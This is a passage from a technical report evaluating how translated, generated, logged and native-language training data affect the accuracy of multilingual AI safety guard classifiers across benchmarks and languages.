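Guards normally do worse outside English, and all three did so on the full set. On the cultural prompts, PolyGuard and CultureGuard scored six or seven points higher in the other languages than in English, while Llama Guard 3, which was not a juror, still scored lower. This is probably because the jury had removed prompts that PolyGuard and similar models classified differently from their labels. Mixtral's rewriting may also have made some prompts more obviously harmful, or the screening may have changed the share of harmful prompts, which affects F1. A score near 96 is therefore weak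 evidence of how these guards would handle unscreened cultural prompts.

One remedy is to clean the data with different models from the ones being tested. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) does this for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. It uses the third- and fourth-ranked classifiers to look for label errors, then evaluates the first- and second-ranked ones on the cleaned test set. Independent guard models are harder to find because so many developers train on WildGuardMix or Aegis 2.0.

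People can provide a more independent check if they read the original language. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) compares four ways of judging 1,200 responses from each of several chatbots: Llama Guard 3 on the original text, Llama Guard 3 on an English translation, GPT-4, and human annotators. The annotators also read translations, so they could miss a threat softened in translation, just as Llama Guard 3 could.

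### How far to trust a difference of one point

When the SEA-Guard team trained its guard three times, the scores differed by less than 0.2 points, and it published the middle result. A one-point gain would be well outside that range. But SEA-Guard used 870,000 examples per language and measured AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. CultureGuard used about 43,000 examples per language and measured F1, which can change if a new run is slightly stricter. Joshi and colleagues give only one score for each version, and Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation once to save computing time, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary if they trained the same guards again.

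The test sets add further uncertainty. MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, and the recall figures imply that CultureGuard's gain of 1.42 points came from catching 32 more prompts across four languages. Thirty of these were in Arabic, Thai or Chinese, where the team counted all 315 prompts as harmful. In English, it apparently counted 34 of the same prompts as benign, so some of those 30 may have been benign too. With 315 prompts, a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about three points. Testing translations of the same prompts reduces that margin less than testing new prompts would.

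A one-point difference from single runs is therefore too small to show whether filtering works. A developer could test this better by training each version several times and adding a control, trained on data from which the same numbers of harmful and benign rows had been deleted at random. If the filtered guard had a higher AUPRC than the control on a test set with benign prompts and labels from native speakers, the improvement would probably come from removing faulty examples.

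## Which source of data gives the more accurate classifier?

No published study appears to have trained one guard model on equal amounts of translated, generated and native examples in the same language. The best evidence comes from projects that used the same model and changed part of its training data. In most of them, the guard did best on text that resembled its training data. Guards trained on translated data and on logged conversations scored about the same on outside tests, while a guard meant for Singapore did far better when trained on comments from Singapore than on public English data. Adding translations improved results in Polish but made them much worse in Tamil.

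### Translated prompts and logged conversations

Kumar and colleagues trained three base models on the translated rows of PolyGuardMix, on its logged conversations, and on both. The table gives average F1 on PolyGuardPrompts and on the four outside test sets, and average recall on eight collections of toxic or harmful texts.

| Base model | Training data | PolyGuardPrompts | Outside test sets | Recall on harmful texts |
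|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Translated | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| | Logged | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| | Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |
| Ministral-8B | Translated | 84.32 | 73.86 | 77.07 |
| | Logged | 63.11 | 75.35 | 85.76 |
| | Both | 83.44 | 73.87 | 77.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Translated | 82.22 | 69.99 | 74.84 |
| | Logged | 59.40 | 65.08 | 72.21 |
| | Both | 80.06 | 70.35 | 78.82 |

Models trained on translated data scored more than 20 points higher on PolyGuardPrompts than those trained on logged conversations, but that test shares its English source with the translated training rows. On the outside test sets, the larger Qwen model scored almost the same with either kind of data. Ministral scored 1.5 points higher with the logs, and the smallest model scored 4.9 points higher with the translations.

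The logs achieved this with 0.43 million rows, compared with 1.47 million translated rows, so each logged conversation seems to have improved the larger models more than each translated row did. Variety is a likely reason. The translated rows are about 87,000 English texts repeated in 17 languages, whereas the logs probably contain several times as many different conversations.

However, the outside tests may favour the logs, because GPT-4o labelled both the logged conversations and two of the test sets, MultiJail and XSafety, which supply eight of the 12 scores in the average. Half of the 12 scores are for English text, so the average only partly measures multilingual accuracy. Ministral's gain of nearly nine points in recall from using the logs alone could simply mean that it flagged more text.

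Training on both the translations and the logs kept nearly all of the accuracy on PolyGuardPrompts. On the other benchmarks, it helped the smallest model most and made little difference to Ministral. Adding the logs helped both larger models most on ToxicChat, whose messages also come from real chatbot users.

### Local comments in Singapore

The choice of data made a much larger difference to LionGuard 2. Tan and colleagues trained the same classifier on Singaporean comments, on public English datasets, and on both. Average F1 was 80.3 with the comments alone, 45.3 with the English data alone, and 81.5 with both. A language model had relabelled the English texts for the project, so a difference in labelling policy shouldn't explain much of the gap.

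Most of the team's test sets contain Singaporean text, so they favor training on local comments in the same way that PolyGuardPrompts favors training on translated rows. That is reasonable for a guard that will be used in Singapore, but developers elsewhere can't use the 35-point gap to judge how much forum comments would improve their own guards.

Local examples also helped a much larger model. Llama Guard 3 scored 55.2 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, and the team's pilot version, fine-tuned on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, scored 89.8. Some of this gain must come from learning GovTech's policy on everyday insults.

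The team then used GPT-4o-mini to translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, and tested the resulting classifiers on the Tamil parts of three Singaporean test sets. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Training data | RabakBench | SGHateCheck | SGToxicGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final mix: 85% Singlish, 15% English | 66.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 | 36.5 | 23.1 |
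| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 | 21.3 | 9.2 |

Adding the translations lowered the score on RabakBench by 28 points, and training on translated Tamil alone was even worse. RabakBench's Tamil texts are also machine translations, which people checked, so a bias against translated training data is unlikely to explain the drop.

After reading some of the output, Tan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini had toned down toxic comments or misunderstood their context. Such label drift makes safe and unsafe texts harder to tell apart. Only 13% of the texts in the final mix were unsafe. If the translated sets had a similar balance, a classifier that separated the two classes poorly would give most texts a low probability of harm and miss many harmful ones at the team's threshold of 0.5.

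This warning concerns translating slang with a general-purpose chatbot model and may not apply to models built or tuned for translation. Singlish comments are also much harder to translate than the plain English prompts in WildGuardMix.

The first two rows of the table also suggest that public English data is useful as a supplement, even though it made a poor training set by itself. The final mix contains no texts entirely in Tamil, yet it beat Singlish alone by 16 to 42 points on the Tamil tests. The team found that 15% English gave the best F1 across its benchmarks.

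### Cultural rewriting

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA compared several guards built on Llama 3.1 8B. The one trained on the English Aegis 2.0 data averaged 64.22 on eight scores covering nine languages. A version trained on translations averaged 81.69. Cultural rewriting raised the average to 82.78, and synthetic jailbreaks raised it to 83.12. Translation therefore accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total improvement.

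The gain from cultural rewriting didn't appear where one would expect it:

| Test | Translated only | With cultural rewriting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard prompts | 84.84 | 85.58 | +0.74 |
| CultureGuard responses | 85.46 | 85.56 | +0.10 |
| PolyGuardPrompts prompts | 74.85 | 78.88 | +4.03 |
| PolyGuardPrompts responses | 71.38 | 70.82 | −0.56 |
| RTP-LX | 90.39 | 89.87 | −0.52 |
| MultiJail | 92.91 | 93.69 | +0.78 |
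| XSafety | 59.88 | 62.90 | +3.02 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 93.81 | 94.90 | +1.09 |

Most of the gain came on XSafety, where stricter guards score higher, and on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, which are translated from a general English test. F1 rose by only 1.1 points on the natively written Aya prompts and fell on RTP-LX, which has a culture-specific part.

The jury that checked the rewritten rows may have contributed to the gain. It included PolyGuard, which had learned the policy of WildGuardMix, and PolyGuardPrompts follows the same policy. Deleting rewritten rows whose labels didn't match the jury's may have moved the training data closer to WildGuardMix. The plain translations apparently didn't go through the jury. Filtering them the same way would have shown how much of the gain came from cultural detail.

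### Adding translations to a small Polish dataset

The evidence from Polish is more favourable to translation. When Krasnodębska and colleagues added translated rows to their 6,487 checked Polish texts, the small HerBERT model gained less than a point on the project's own test, but two 8-billion-parameter models gained much more. The table shows macro F1, including scores on a copy of the test with typing errors and missing accents.

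| Model | Polish texts only | With translations | Polish texts only, noisy test | With translations, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | 92.7 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 87.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.9 | 93.8 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| Llama-PLLuM | 81.5 | 92.9 | 72.1 | 74.8 |

The clean test comes from the same collection as the checked Polish texts, so it should favour models trained on those texts. Adding translations to the training data still improved all three models. Llama-PLLuM, a general model adapted to Polish, gained 11 points, mostly from the first 8,029 translated rows. Llama Guard 3, which had already learned to classify harm, gained nothing from those rows and about five points from the rest.

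A developer with a few thousand checked examples would therefore probably benefit from adding translations, at least when fine-tuning a large model. The experiment can't show which source helps more per example, because it used 22 times as many translated rows as checked ones.

### Finished guards on South-East Asian prompts

Comparisons between finished guards are weaker evidence because the guards differ in much more than their training data. *SEA-Guard* reports the most relevant comparisons. The table shows AUPRC on the hardest cultural part of SEA-SafeguardBench, in which users ask for content about local subjects.

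| Guard | Training data | Prompts, English | Prompts, regional languages | Responses, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-8B | Generated examples about the region | 61.2 | 59.0 | 71.3 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5-7B) | Translations and logged conversations | 53.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Human-labelled, synthetic and translated examples | 54.2 | 47.6 | 71.1 |
| LionGuard 2 | Mostly Singaporean comments | 46.7 | 41.9 | 40.3 |
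| ShieldGemma 27B | No regional data | 58.7 | 59.4 | 58.2 |

SEA-Guard leads PolyGuard by 18 points on prompts in the regional languages but by only 7 on prompts in English. Thai is the only regional language in PolyGuard's training data. More than half of the 18-point gap may therefore come from missing languages rather than from a lack of local subjects in translated data.

ShieldGemma 27B slightly outscored SEA-Guard-8B on the regional-language prompts, although it was trained without any regional data. Its size, more than three times SEA-Guard's, doesn't fully explain its score, because the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 51.8, almost 11 points above the much larger PolyGuard. ShieldGemma 27B did far worse on responses, where Qwen3Guard almost matched SEA-Guard. Of the five guards, only SEA-Guard was near the top on both prompts and responses.

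The differences were much smaller on the benchmark's in-the-wild cultural prompts. In the regional languages, SEA-Guard-8B scored 98.6, Qwen3Guard-8B 98.0, ShieldGemma 27B 96.0 and PolyGuard 94.9. Regional training data seems to matter most when recognizing that a request is harmful requires local knowledge.

SEA-Guard had other advantages on this benchmark. Some of its developers also made the benchmark, and both divide a scale of harm into equal thirds called safe, sensitive and harmful. The other guards were trained on different policies. The SEA-Guard team also trained several base models on 100,000 examples and kept those that did well on the test sets, so its scores may partly reflect that selection.

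The choice of base model can have a larger effect than the data. When Tan and colleagues kept LionGuard 2's training texts and changed only the embedding model, F1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench ranged from 44.6 to 88.1. *MKJ at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), on detecting polarised posts, reports that F1 rose in five languages, fell in five and stayed the same in one after the team added translated examples. These results are hard to interpret because the team apparently replaced the baseline model for most languages at the same time.

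Test sets from the same project can also exaggerate a guard's lead. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its guard beat CultureGuard by about 5.6 points of macro F1 in Indian languages. But the team made both their training and test data largely by translating CultureGuard's dataset into ten languages, and CultureGuard had trained on only one of those, Hindi. The paper also says that culture-specific and jailbreak examples each improved the guard, but its tables appear to compare one finished model's scores on different parts of the test, which can't show what each kind of training data contributed.

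### Does general safety data dilute local data?

In preliminary experiments for SEA-Guard, adding general safety data improved results on general tests but lowered accuracy on cultural ones. The team thinks the additional data shifted training towards general subjects. *SEA-Guard* gives no figures for these experiments, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The team left out the general data, which seems to have done little harm. SEA-Guard-8B scored 93.0 on the benchmark's general prompts in regional languages, compared with 91.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which was trained on general data. On general responses, SEA-Guard-8B scored 89.0, just below Qwen3Guard-8B's 89.7.

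In Singapore, by contrast, LionGuard 2 worked best with a mix that included 15% English data. The amount of training data could explain the difference. LionGuard 2 had only about 26,000 training texts, so a few thousand English ones would have added examples of many harms that local comments rarely mention. SEA-Guard's 870,000 examples per language already covered 53 topics, including crime, scams and mental health, which left less for general data to add.

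### Translated tests favour translated training data

Machine translation leaves traces in a text, such as unusual word order or overly literal phrases. A model trained on translations can learn these patterns, which help it on a machine-translated test. *XTREME* (2020) measured this in question answering with mBERT, an early multilingual model. When trained on translations, mBERT scored 4.0 F1 points higher on machine-translated tests than on the standard human-translated ones. When trained only on English, it scored 2.9 points lower. The machine-translated tests therefore exaggerated the benefit of translated training data by 6.9 points, mostly because of Thai.

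A bias that large would outweigh many of the differences between guards. It may be smaller today, since translation systems have improved, and smaller still on PolyGuardPrompts, which used a different translator from the training data. But it probably hasn't disappeared. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reviews more recent research and concludes that translation effects are systematic and can change the outcome of an evaluation.

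Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that translated phrasing always matters. They tested chatbots on MultiJail and XSafety and found 22 model configurations that were least safe in English. If translated phrasing had made the chatbots less safe, these configurations should have been safer in English than in the other languages. However, the chatbots hadn't necessarily been trained on translated phrasing. A guard trained on translations has learned that phrasing, so it could still gain an advantage from it. Zhang and colleagues accept that only a natively written test with matching prompts in each language would fully settle the question.

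*Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared native and translated training data for chatbots. There was a clear difference between the two on natively written tests and on tests in which the chatbot had to write an answer, especially among the better models, but not on other tests. The same could be true of guards. All four outside test sets in Kumar and colleagues' experiment rely on translation for most of their languages, so they could have hidden an advantage of the logged conversations.

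### The closest experiment to an equal comparison

*Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (Khullar, Nkemelu et al., 2023) offers a more controlled comparison of data sources. The researchers trained mBERT to detect hateful posts in Hindi and Vietnamese. Every training set contained 450 non-hateful posts and 100 hateful ones that people had written in the target language. The researchers then added 50 to 350 more hateful posts from a single source, in steps of 50.

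The first source was more original posts, and the second was machine-translated English posts. For the third, the team replaced the people and groups attacked in the English posts with local targets and translated the rest. For the fourth, BLOOM, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, wrote new posts based on examples in the target language. The table gives the average macro F1 over the seven steps.

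| Added hateful posts | Hindi | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.3 |
| Original posts | 87.2 | 65.8 |
| Machine-translated | 84.7 | 63.0 |
| Translated with local targets | 85.5 | 62.4 |
| Written by BLOOM | 84.9 | 63.9 |

Original posts gave the highest score in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The other sources added about a point or less in Hindi and slightly lowered the average in Vietnamese. Replacing the targets helped in Hindi but not in Vietnamese, perhaps because the team's list of Vietnamese targets included fewer individuals.

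The design probably exaggerates the value of original posts. Only the hateful class contained translated or generated text, so the classifier could learn to treat signs of translation as signs of hate. That would be useless on the test set, where people wrote every post. The original training posts also came from the same collection as the test set.

On Hindi-English posts from a different source, the advantage of more data disappeared. The classifier scored 50.8 without added posts. With translated posts, its score fell from 45.9 to 41.5 as the team added more, while with BLOOM's posts it scored 51 to 52. Even adding original posts tended to lower the score. BLOOM is also a weak generator by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how examples from a modern model would compare.

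Generated data did better than machine translation in a study of commonsense reasoning. *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) machine-translated 1,000 training examples into each of Javanese and Sundanese. It also used language models to write 12,000 examples across both languages and kept the best tenth, or about 600 per language. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) summarises the result as showing that generated data can be better than machine translation for training a classifier. The strict selection may have contributed, since the translations apparently were not filtered in the same way.

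The source of the labels matters as well as the source of the text. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) compares human-labelled hate-speech data with 240,000 texts labelled by several language models. In Vietnamese, training only on the machine-labelled texts gave slightly lower scores than training on the human-labelled data, although only 6,600 of the machine-labelled texts were Vietnamese. Combining the two raised the overall F1 of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 10.6 points to 65.4.

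## Does every language need its own training data?

A language probably doesn't need its own training data for harms that people recognise everywhere, such as bomb-making, as long as the guard's base model can already handle that language. In several experiments, guards scored almost as well in languages missing from their training data as in those included. However, most of those experiments used translated tests, so they give little evidence about local slang and insults.

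### Why a label carries over

A guard model usually starts as a language model trained on text in many languages. The model represents each text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers even when their languages differ. When a developer trains the guard on English examples, it learns to use these numbers to separate harmful texts from harmless ones. If the Thai for "how do I build a bomb?" has numbers close enough to those of the English, the guard classifies it as harmful too, even though the developer gave it no Thai examples. This effect is called cross-lingual transfer.

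Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, measured how close translations lie with a universality score:

U = average of cos(e_i, l_i) − average of cos(e_i, l_j) for i ≠ j

Here e_i, l_i and l_j are the model's representations of an English sentence, its translation, and some other translated sentence. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. A U of zero means that a translation is no closer to its original than a random sentence is.

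The team calculated the score for each layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and across 53 natural languages it peaked at layer 57 of 81. They then translated 2,800 examples from the first Aegis dataset into 72 other languages, 20 of them ciphers such as Base64, and used half of the languages to train a very small classifier on that layer's output. The classifier's average accuracy on four toxicity tests was 73.4% with layer 57, but only 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer.

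The classifier averaged 81.9% in the languages left out of its training, while PolyGuard, which was fine-tuned on those languages, averaged 75.1%. The classifier's lead came entirely from five test sets that contain only harmful prompts. PolyGuard scored about a point higher on the two that also contain benign text, so the small classifier may just flag more text as harmful. Still, it came close with very little training, which suggests that the base model already contained most of the information the classifier needed.

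Accuracy also tended to be higher in languages where Llama was good at an unrelated task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Transfer is therefore likely to be weakest in the languages the base model handles worst, which usually also have the fewest labelled examples.

### How far English alone goes

NVIDIA's English guard averaged 64.2 over nine languages, against 81.7 for the version trained on translations. The gap was much larger for prompts than for responses, as these F1 scores from Joshi and colleagues show:

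| Test | English data only | Translated data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard prompts | 63.9 | 84.8 | +20.9 |
| CultureGuard responses | 79.0 | 85.5 | +6.5 |
| PolyGuardPrompts prompts | 57.6 | 74.9 | +17.2 |
| PolyGuardPrompts responses | 68.5 | 71.4 | +2.9 |

Responses are usually longer than prompts, so a guard that can interpret only part of the text may still have enough information to classify it. A developer who can obtain only a little multilingual data should probably prioritize prompts.

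Where transfer is weak, guards mostly miss harmful text rather than block harmless text. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained for eight languages, had 95.7% precision but only 58.1% recall on PolyGuardPrompts. On RTP-LX, it had 95.5% precision and 29.4% recall. Language doesn't explain all of the missed harm, because Llama Guard 3's taxonomy has no category for the everyday insults in RTP-LX. An operator could still recover some of it by lowering the guard's threshold for flagging text in weak languages. Choosing that threshold takes a few hundred labelled examples per language, far fewer than training does.

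The drop is also clear in African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 on the UbuntuGuard test fell from 50.2 when the policy and dialogue were in English to 37.6 when both were in an African language.

Even a guard model trained on a very wide range of languages can perform better in some than in others. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares the Qwen guard's labels with human labels on answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. The labels matched on 100% of the answers in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The annotators read Korean translations, so mistranslations may explain some of the disagreement. With only 50 prompts, the Swahili figure could also be off by 13 points either way.

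### How many training languages are enough?

Joshi and colleagues trained versions of CultureGuard on two to 12 languages and tested each version on 17. They started with English and Hindi, added Arabic and Japanese, then Spanish and Chinese, then French, German and Thai, and finally Dutch, Italian and Korean. The table shows average harmful F1.

| Training languages | Test languages not in training | CultureGuard prompts | CultureGuard responses | PolyGuardPrompts prompts | PolyGuardPrompts responses |
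|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 70.7 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 13 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 73.3 |
| 6 | 11 | 84.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| 9 | 8 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 73.1 |
| 12 | 5 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 73.2 |

Going from two languages to four added between four and eight points. Adding eight more languages made almost no difference.

These averages mix languages that were in the training data with languages that weren't, so they don't measure transfer directly, but they limit how much a language can have gained from its own data. The 12-language version was trained on eight more of the test languages than the four-language version, and its average on CultureGuard prompts was 1.04 points higher. If the other nine languages stayed the same, the eight gained an average of 1.04 × 17 / 8, or 2.2 points. On PolyGuardPrompts, the same calculation gives an average gain of one point.

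The nine-language version appears to be the finished CultureGuard, which averaged 85.15 on prompts in its nine training languages and 84.95 over all 17. The eight unseen languages must therefore have averaged about 84.7, nearly as high as the trained ones on this test.

Even one extra language seems to help a great deal. The guard trained on English and Hindi scored 79.1 on CultureGuard prompts over 17 languages, whereas the English guard scored 63.9 over nine. The guards also differ in other ways, since NVIDIA's newer data includes cultural rewriting and probably synthetic jailbreaks. Still, training on the same kinds of harm in two languages should make a guard less reliant on English wording.

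Each language added in the experiment presumably brought its own training rows, so some of the early gain may come from having twice as much data. The test languages are also relatively easy. The eight that the nine-language version hadn't seen (Czech, Danish, Dutch, Finnish, Hebrew, Italian, Korean and Portuguese) all have plenty of digital text. Both tests are translated from English, so they don't test whether the guard recognises a Danish insult that has no English equivalent.

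### CREST: choosing languages by similarity

If a few languages are enough, a developer has to decide which ones. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, grouped languages by how a model represents them:

1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into 100 languages.
2. They ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual model pre-trained on those languages, and averaged its representations to get one point per language.
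3. They grouped the points into eight clusters with k-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together.
4. They chose one or two languages from each cluster, 13 in all: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese.
5. They translated Aegis 2.0 into those languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on the result.

The larger of the two resulting guards has about 0.5 billion parameters. Bansal and Mishra say it supports 100 languages, but that is the number of languages in XLM-R's pre-training, and they tested the guard in far fewer. In 11 languages that they class as low-resource and that were not in its training data, it averaged between 82.6 and 86.3 F1 on six safety tests, compared with 86.3 in English.

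Those averages hide some serious failures, because three of the tests contain only harmful prompts, and a guard that flags too much can still score well on them. The table separates these three tests from two that include benign prompts.

| Language | Three harmful-only tests | Aegis 2.0 | JailbreakBench behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 88.7 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Slovenian | 90.0 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
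| Marathi | 89.9 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Hausa | 89.2 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| Icelandic | 87.0 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Thai | 90.3 | 79.8 | 68.6 |

Thai has the highest score in the first column and the lowest in the last. Half of JailbreakBench's behaviours are benign, so a guard that blocked everything would score 66.7. CREST scored only slightly higher than that in Thai, despite a seemingly good average of 84.7 across six tests. Bansal and Mishra attribute the weaker results in Icelandic to its complex word forms, which XLM-R splits into many small pieces.

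To test the clusters, they trained separate guards on Hindi, on Chinese and on both, then averaged F1 over six languages from each cluster.

| Tested on | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Chinese | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indic languages | 86.3 | 82.7 | 87.6 |
| East and South-East Asian languages | 85.1 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

Choosing a language from the right cluster added 3.6 points for the Indic languages but less than one for the others. The gain from combining Hindi and Chinese may not be real, because a guard that was merely stricter would show the same pattern. In both clusters, the combined guard scored higher than either single-language guard on the three harmful-only tests but lower than the better of the two on Aegis 2.0 and the JailbreakBench behaviours.

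Within the Indic cluster, the choice of training language mattered more. A guard trained on Hindi averaged 85.6 over 15 Indic languages, one trained on Kannada 84.8, and one trained on Sindhi only 78.0. XLM-R's pretraining data contains less Sindhi, and the Sindhi translations may also have been worse.

For a developer, the most relevant result is that the Hindi guard did about as well in Assamese and Sindhi as guards trained on those languages. It scored 83.9 in Assamese, against 84.7 for a guard trained on translated Assamese, and 86.1 in Sindhi, against 85.6 for the one trained on Sindhi. Machine-translating a dataset into a small language may therefore add almost nothing if the guard has already learned from a large related language. Examples from native speakers could still help, but the machine-translated tests would be unlikely to show it.

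### Translating each message into English

A developer can also avoid multilingual training by translating every message into English before an English guard classifies it. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) takes this approach. It detects the language of a message, translates the message with a fine-tuned version of mBART-50, an open translation model for 50 languages, and passes the English text to a classifier with 3 billion parameters. The classifier writes a short assessment before it gives a label.

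To train the translator, they used Google Cloud to translate about 39,000 chatbot responses into 132 languages, which produced roughly 5 million pairs of a translation and its English original. They chose safety data because they suspected that mBART-50 had been trained on little harmful text. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in the languages it already covered. In languages new to the model, the score rose from 3.6 to 19.1, which is still poor.

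The classifier labelled 97.2% of the English test texts correctly, but the full system managed only 70.4% across the 132 languages. About 55% of the texts were harmful, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 55%. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to the translator. The problem wasn't limited to small languages:

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3, reading the original |
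|---|---|---|
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |

French is one of the easiest languages to translate into English, so a score of 70% on French suggests a fault in this translator rather than in the approach. Adding 82 languages with limited data probably made the translator worse at some languages it could already translate.

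Meta's *Translate, then Detect* is a fairer test because it includes better translators and posts that people wrote and labelled. It compares the best translating system with the best classifier that reads the original, using AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Translation won in 13 of 16 languages when the classifier had not been trained on data from the same source as the test. It raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.57 to 0.67 in Thai. But in four of the 13 (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both systems scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, so those wins are weak evidence for translation.

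Translation beat classifiers trained on matching data in only three of seven languages. One was Amharic, where its AUC of 0.99 is suspiciously high. Refusals by the translator, Llama 3.1 8B, may have revealed which posts were toxic. In Russian, the classifier trained on Russian comments scored 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the translation system. Native training data therefore seems worth using where it exists, with translation as a reasonable fallback. However, translation helped least in languages with little digital text because the translations were worse.

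Translation errors have different effects in training data than in prompts translated at the time of use. A developer may find and remove a mistranslated training prompt before release, and the guard still reads users' own words. But if a system translates a user's "hotwire a car" as "warm a car", it lets the request through. An attacker can also rephrase a request until its translation sounds less harmful. However, an operator can replace a poor translator without retraining the guard, and a policy change requires new training data only in English.

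Translating at the time of use also delays the answer. Verma and colleagues timed several guards on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, and Llama Guard 3 took 87 seconds while PolyGuard took 410, or about 0.2 and 0.8 seconds per prompt. A translating system has to translate the whole message into English before a guard like these can start, and X-Guard then adds several sentences of reasoning. The delay is worse for chatbot answers. A guard that reads the original can check an answer word by word as it appears, but a translator often has to wait for the whole sentence because word order differs between languages.

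Translation may help with mixed-language messages. In a "sandwich" attack, a harmful question sits between harmless ones in other languages. X-Guard, which translates the questions one at a time, labelled 83 of 100 such tests correctly, compared with 62 for Llama Guard 3.

### Common harms and local ones

Bramhecha and colleagues tested whether the ability to detect cultural harms transfers less well to new languages than the ability to detect general ones. They trained IndicGuard on English and ten Indian languages, then tested it on Assamese, Dogri, Konkani, Maithili, Nepali and Sanskrit, which were not in its training data. The table compares average F1 in the ten Indian training languages with average F1 in the six unseen ones.

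| Type of text | Training languages | Unseen languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 86.7 | 77.8 | −9.0 |
| Culturally adapted prompts | 85.1 | 77.8 | −7.3 |
| General responses | 86.9 | 79.9 | −7.0 |
| Culturally adapted responses | 82.3 | 74.2 | −8.1 |

Their results give little support to their conclusion that culture-bound text is harder to transfer. The guard already scored lower on culturally adapted responses in its training languages, and moving to an unseen language lowered the score by only about one extra point. For prompts, scores fell less on the cultural texts than on the general ones. This is probably because the cultural examples were machine-translated from Hindi. A Konkani test prompt might mention caste or a festival, but it wouldn't contain an insult that only Konkani speakers use. A guard can handle a cultural subject in a new language if its training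 data covers that subject in another language.

Words whose meaning depends on who uses them are harder. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guards, on pairs of hateful and harmless texts with similar wording in 11 languages. In English, for example, "queer" can be an insult or part of a sentence about fighting for queer rights. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system separated hateful from harmless texts less well than a single native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

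More data in other languages wouldn't fix all of these failures, because some also occur in English. On an earlier English test, four models correctly passed harmless swearing almost every time but got only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs right. If a guard has learned in English that a slur is always hateful, it will make the same mistake in every language where it recognises the word. Paired harmful and benign examples, like those in *HaloGuard 1.0*, could help.

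Sabadin and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour, such as asking for secrecy or demanding payment, should transfer between languages better than harmful vocabulary, because people do these things in every language. This is plausible but untested, as no suitable multilingual test exists. Some messages also can't be judged without knowing who sent them, which training data in any language can't supply. For example, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming when a strange adult sends it to a child but harmless when a sibling is planning a surprise.

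A language most clearly needs its own examples for local terms. Translating a message into English first doesn't help with the South-East Asian slur "banana", since the English word is still "banana". LionGuard 2's low score in Tamil shows that a guard can do badly when it relies on transfer from other languages to detect local abuse. Native speakers could concentrate on such terms, since the guard already recognises requests for bomb-making instructions.

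## What each method costs

Suppose a developer wants training data in one new language at the scale of WildGuardMix's training split (86,759 rows). Machine-translating those rows costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Generating new rows and having a language model label and check them costs several thousand dollars. Paying native speakers to label that many texts costs about $78,000 at the wage SEA-Guard's team paid, excluding the cost of writing the prompts. These estimates depend heavily on assumptions about text length, working speed and pay.

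### Translating the rows

Al Sahili and colleagues projected that translating their 2,113 English test items into 11 languages with GPT-5-mini would cost $97 for 23,243 translations, or about 0.42 cents each. At that price, translating 86,759 rows would cost about $360.

The projection is based on a trial of only 14 items, all translated into Thai. The model used about 73% of its output tokens (the word fragments OpenAI bills for) on reasoning rather than translation. The number of tokens also varies by language, so the same text could cost more in Thai than in French.

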